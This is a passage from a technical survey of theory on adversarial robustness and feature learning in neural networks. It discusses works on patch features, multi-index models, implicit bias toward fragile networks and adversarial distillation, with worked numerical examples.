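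The attack also differs from the usual attacks on CIFAR-10 images, whose perturbations are far shorter than the images themselves. With d = 1,000,000 and k = 10, the attack's ℓ∞ radius of k^(−1.75), or 0.018, allows an ℓ2 perturbation about 18 times as long as the input.

Even on its own data, the bound would not show that robustness requires learning. When M is the identity, the robust classifier needs only a threshold on each coordinate, and a fixed kernel built from such thresholds would be robust from the start. The obstacle is that the NTK's neurons point in random directions. This fits the frozen-kernel experiments, in which a kernel taken from an adversarially trained network did far better than a random one. The bound also depends on the limit on width, because the universality argument of Gao and colleagues shows that a sufficiently wide random network can approximate the robust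 classifier, although the width may be exponential in d.

### Strong features in few patches

In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, each neuron has a robust part and a small fragile part. Li and Li study adversarial training on image-like data in which robust and fragile features occupy different patches of the input. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many others contain a weak one, such as fur texture. The perturbation radius is large enough to erase the weak features but not the strong ones.

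Their simulation has 16 patches, of which one contains a robust feature of strength 2 and the other 15 contain a fragile feature of strength 1. The ℓ∞ radius is 1.2. The activation function is cubic near zero, so a filter's alignment A with a feature grows at a rate proportional to A² times the sum of the feature's cubed strengths over the patches. That sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the fragile one.

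Growth proportional to A² accelerates sharply, so a moderate advantage determines which alignment becomes large. If both start equal, the fragile one rises steeply when the robust one has only about doubled. The network then fits its training examples, the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes, and the robust alignment stays small. Li and Li prove that clean training on such data ends with almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

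Under adversarial training, the attack begins to erase the weak patches once the network depends on them, which stops their alignment from growing. The attack can reduce the strong patch's strength from 2 to no less than 0.8, so the robust alignment still grows at no less than about 6% of its clean rate. In the simulation, robust test accuracy stayed at zero until roughly epoch 150 and then rose.

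The theorem states that the final network withstands every perturbation within the radius, which seems too strong. Suppose each filter is a large multiple of its class's robust feature. An adversary can add 1.2 units of a wrong class's robust feature to all 16 patches. In units of the filter's length, this raises the wrong class's score to about 19, while the correct class's score starts at only 2. The same attack works on all data that the theorem covers, because weak patches must be numerous enough to dominate clean training. The attack used in training only lowers the correct class's score, so the network is not trained to resist this one. The analysis still explains how adversarial training can shift a network from weak features to strong ones.

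Li and Li report the same shift on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but their test is partly circular because they build the images with "robust features" from the internal representation of one adversarially trained network, and then show that another adversarially trained network does well on them.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found a similar effect in a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. Seventy features had an amplitude of 0.2 and thirty had an amplitude of 6. Adversarial training dropped exactly the seventy weak ones at every sparsity level tested, whereas purification cleans each feature without removing any. The result is not very surprising given the thirtyfold difference in amplitude, and the task is reconstruction rather than classification.

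Both works show that adversarial training can change which features a network uses, but neither compares its network with a fixed kernel. A kernel that weights strong patches more heavily might also be robust on such data.

### Targets that depend on few directions

Learning features can also reduce the number of examples needed. In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024) study regression where the average label depends on x only through a few directions, such as 2 out of 1,000. They prove that there is an optimal robust predictor that depends only on these directions if the adversary's perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm and the coordinates of x along these directions are statistically independent of the rest.

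Averaging any predictor f over the irrelevant coordinates gives a function h of the relevant ones alone, and h is at least as robust as f. An adversary's worst perturbation against h lies in the relevant directions and does not depend on the irrelevant coordinates. The same perturbation gives f at least as large a mean squared error, because replacing predictions by their average cannot raise that error.

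Clean training can therefore find the right directions, and only the output layer needs adversarial training. The number of extra examples needed for this second stage does not depend on d. The first stage needs on the order of d examples if the target is a polynomial in one direction, and d² for certain polynomials in several directions. For d = 1,000, this is a thousand or a million examples, times factors that depend on the desired accuracy. These results bound the adversarial risk on new inputs, not only the robust training loss, but they assume that the second stage solves its min-max problem exactly.

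Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues do not prove a lower bound for fixed kernels, but kernels that treat all directions alike generally need about d^p examples to learn a polynomial of degree p on such inputs, even without an adversary. For p = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about a billion examples.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the target is the first coordinate and the second coordinate is an exact copy of it. The average of the two predicts just as well as the first alone, but its weight vector has length 0.71 instead of 1, so an ℓ2 adversary can change it less. The best robust predictor therefore uses a direction that the target does not. Pixels in real images correlate strongly, so this is a serious restriction. An ℓ∞ adversary can change a linear output by up to r times the sum of the absolute weights, so a robust predictor may do better to drop small weights, which also changes the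 direction.

In experiments with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, adversarial training of all layers from random weights did considerably worse than clean training followed by adversarial training, although every step used fresh data. The attack radius was 1, so an adversary could shift the relevant coordinate by a full standard deviation, which probably hid much of the signal that the first layer needed. On CIFAR-10, starting with clean training made little difference in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments and slightly lowered robust accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments. The benefit of starting with clean training may therefore depend on the data or on how strong the attack is relative to the signal.

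### When training prefers fragile features

Clean training produced useful features in the last example, but in other cases it moves the weights far from their initial values and still produces a fragile network. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for two-layer ReLU networks trained on n nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d.

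A robust network for these inputs is easy to write down. Each neuron's weight vector points toward one training example, and the neuron has a threshold that only this example exceeds. Changing a prediction at a training input then takes a perturbation of order √d, comparable to the distance between examples.

Once a ReLU network fits all labels, further gradient descent on the logistic loss with very small steps drives its weights towards a direction that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for the smallest weights fitting every label with a margin of 1. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network satisfying these conditions is fragile. A single perturbation along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with a length of order √(d/n), changes the prediction at every training input if its sign is chosen for each input.

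Keeping weights small favors networks in which examples share neurons. If we ignore the thresholds and define a neuron's size as the length of its input weights times the magnitude of its output weight, then fitting 100 perpendicular examples with separate neurons takes a total size of 100/√d. Using one neuron along the sum of the 50 positive examples and another along the sum of the 50 negative ones reduces the total to about 14/√d. But each shared neuron makes the output about seven times as steep as a neuron that fits a single example does.

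The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights from which training reaches zero loss. This includes networks that start out lazy, because logistic loss keeps making the weights grow after the network fits all labels. However, convergence may take very long, and the theorem does not cover robustness before then. For random inputs, it also requires a sample size n of at most about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. A variant instead limits the number of examples that lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, the same perturbation still changed almost all predictions when n was much larger than d, and the size of the perturbation did not depend on width.

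When inputs are nearly perpendicular and their labels are arbitrary, there is no pattern that generalizes to new inputs. Frei and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, therefore use clustered data, where training leads to high clean accuracy on new inputs. Suppose there are 100 tight clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀ are perpendicular unit vectors. Two shared neurons, one along the sum of the positive centres and one along the sum of the negative centres, classify every cluster correctly.

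An adversary who starts at a positive centre can move slightly away from every positive centre and towards every negative one. Moving 1/100 along each centre makes the two neurons' outputs equal, and the total distance is only 1/√100 = 0.1. If the network instead has a separate neuron with a threshold of 1/2 for each cluster, the adversary needs a perturbation of about 0.71, half the distance between two centres, to change the class. Both networks are equally accurate on clean inputs, but training favours the less robust two-neuron network.

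With the fixed two-layer ReLU kernel given earlier, the minimum-norm interpolant on the 100 centres also fails in the same direction, at a radius of about 0.16. It is slightly more robust than the network with shared neurons and much less robust than the network with separate ones. So on this data, the features that clean training learns may be slightly less robust than the kernel's fixed features.

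Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, reply that the problem is the activation function. They replace ReLU with a polynomial version, which essentially raises a neuron's response to a power. A unit-length neuron pointing along the sum of 50 cluster centres has a response of 0.14 to each centre and 7 in total, while a neuron pointing at a single centre has a total response of 1. Early in training, ReLU neurons therefore gain most by turning towards the class average. If the activation cubes the response, the first neuron's total falls to 0.14 while the second's stays at 1, so neurons gain more by turning towards a single centre.

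Min and Vidal argue that neurons then tend to learn the separate cluster centres. The resulting classifier is accurate on clean inputs and withstands attacks up to a constant radius, regardless of the number of clusters. A similar change might help on Li and Li's data. In their simulation, an activation that grows with the fourth power would give the strong patch a weight of 2⁴ = 16 against 15 for the weak ones, so the robust feature would grow slightly faster. A detail of the architecture can therefore affect whether training finds robust features, even if the data and training method stay the same.

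The conflict also disappears when there are only two clusters, with centres at μ and −μ. A single direction then separates the classes, and sharing neurons within a class does no harm. Li and Li note that in linear models of such data, clean training and adversarial training against an ℓ2 adversary both converge to the same maximum-margin classifier. Wang, Zhang and Arora's theorem on benign overfitting in adversarial training also uses two such clusters. The robust classifier it needs is essentially linear, so the theorem is weak evidence that robustness requires learned features.

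### Features beyond a network's capacity

A network may also be unable to represent the robust features that some examples require. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for CIFAR-10 training images that adversarially trained networks consistently fail to classify. For each architecture, they compared 60 trained networks, each at the epoch where its robust accuracy peaked. All 60 failed on 8,979 of the 50,000 images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. The number falls as network size increases, so corrupt images alone do not explain the failures.

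They use these images to explain why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student in adversarial distillation, where a student network trains on perturbed inputs to match the teacher's output probabilities. In their model, most examples contain a robust feature that the student can learn, and a few contain another that it cannot represent. Every example also has patches of random noise.

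A teacher that has learned both features gives confident labels to the difficult examples. The student can match these labels only by memorizing the examples' noise patches, and the memorized noise eventually outweighs the robust feature it has learned. If the teacher has not learned the second feature, it assigns equal probabilities to both classes on those examples, so the student does not need to memorize noise to match them. Lee and Chung also find on real images that a teacher's uncertainty about the difficult examples is a good indicator of the student's robustness.

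This account of robust overfitting differs from the kernel explanations of Fu and Wang and of Zhang and Li because it depends on weights moving to memorize individual examples. Its theory covers at most on the order of log d difficult examples. For d = 3,072, log d is about 8, whereas ResNet-18 had more than 5,000 difficult examples. The attack in the model also never changes the noise patches during training, so the student cannot learn that they are unreliable.

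Mean-field theory describes infinitely wide networks whose neurons move during training, so it could in principle give a more general account. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cite work that proves global convergence for clean training of two-layer networks in this limit. Part of that argument should extend to adversarial training. The network's output is an average over neurons, so it is linear in their distribution. The maximum of convex losses is convex, so the robust training loss is a convex function of that distribution. But a proof that this loss converges would not bound robust accuracy on new inputs or determine what kind of features the neurons learn. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave open what representation forms when all layers train adversarially, and their experiments suggest that it can be worse than the one from clean training, even with unlimited data.
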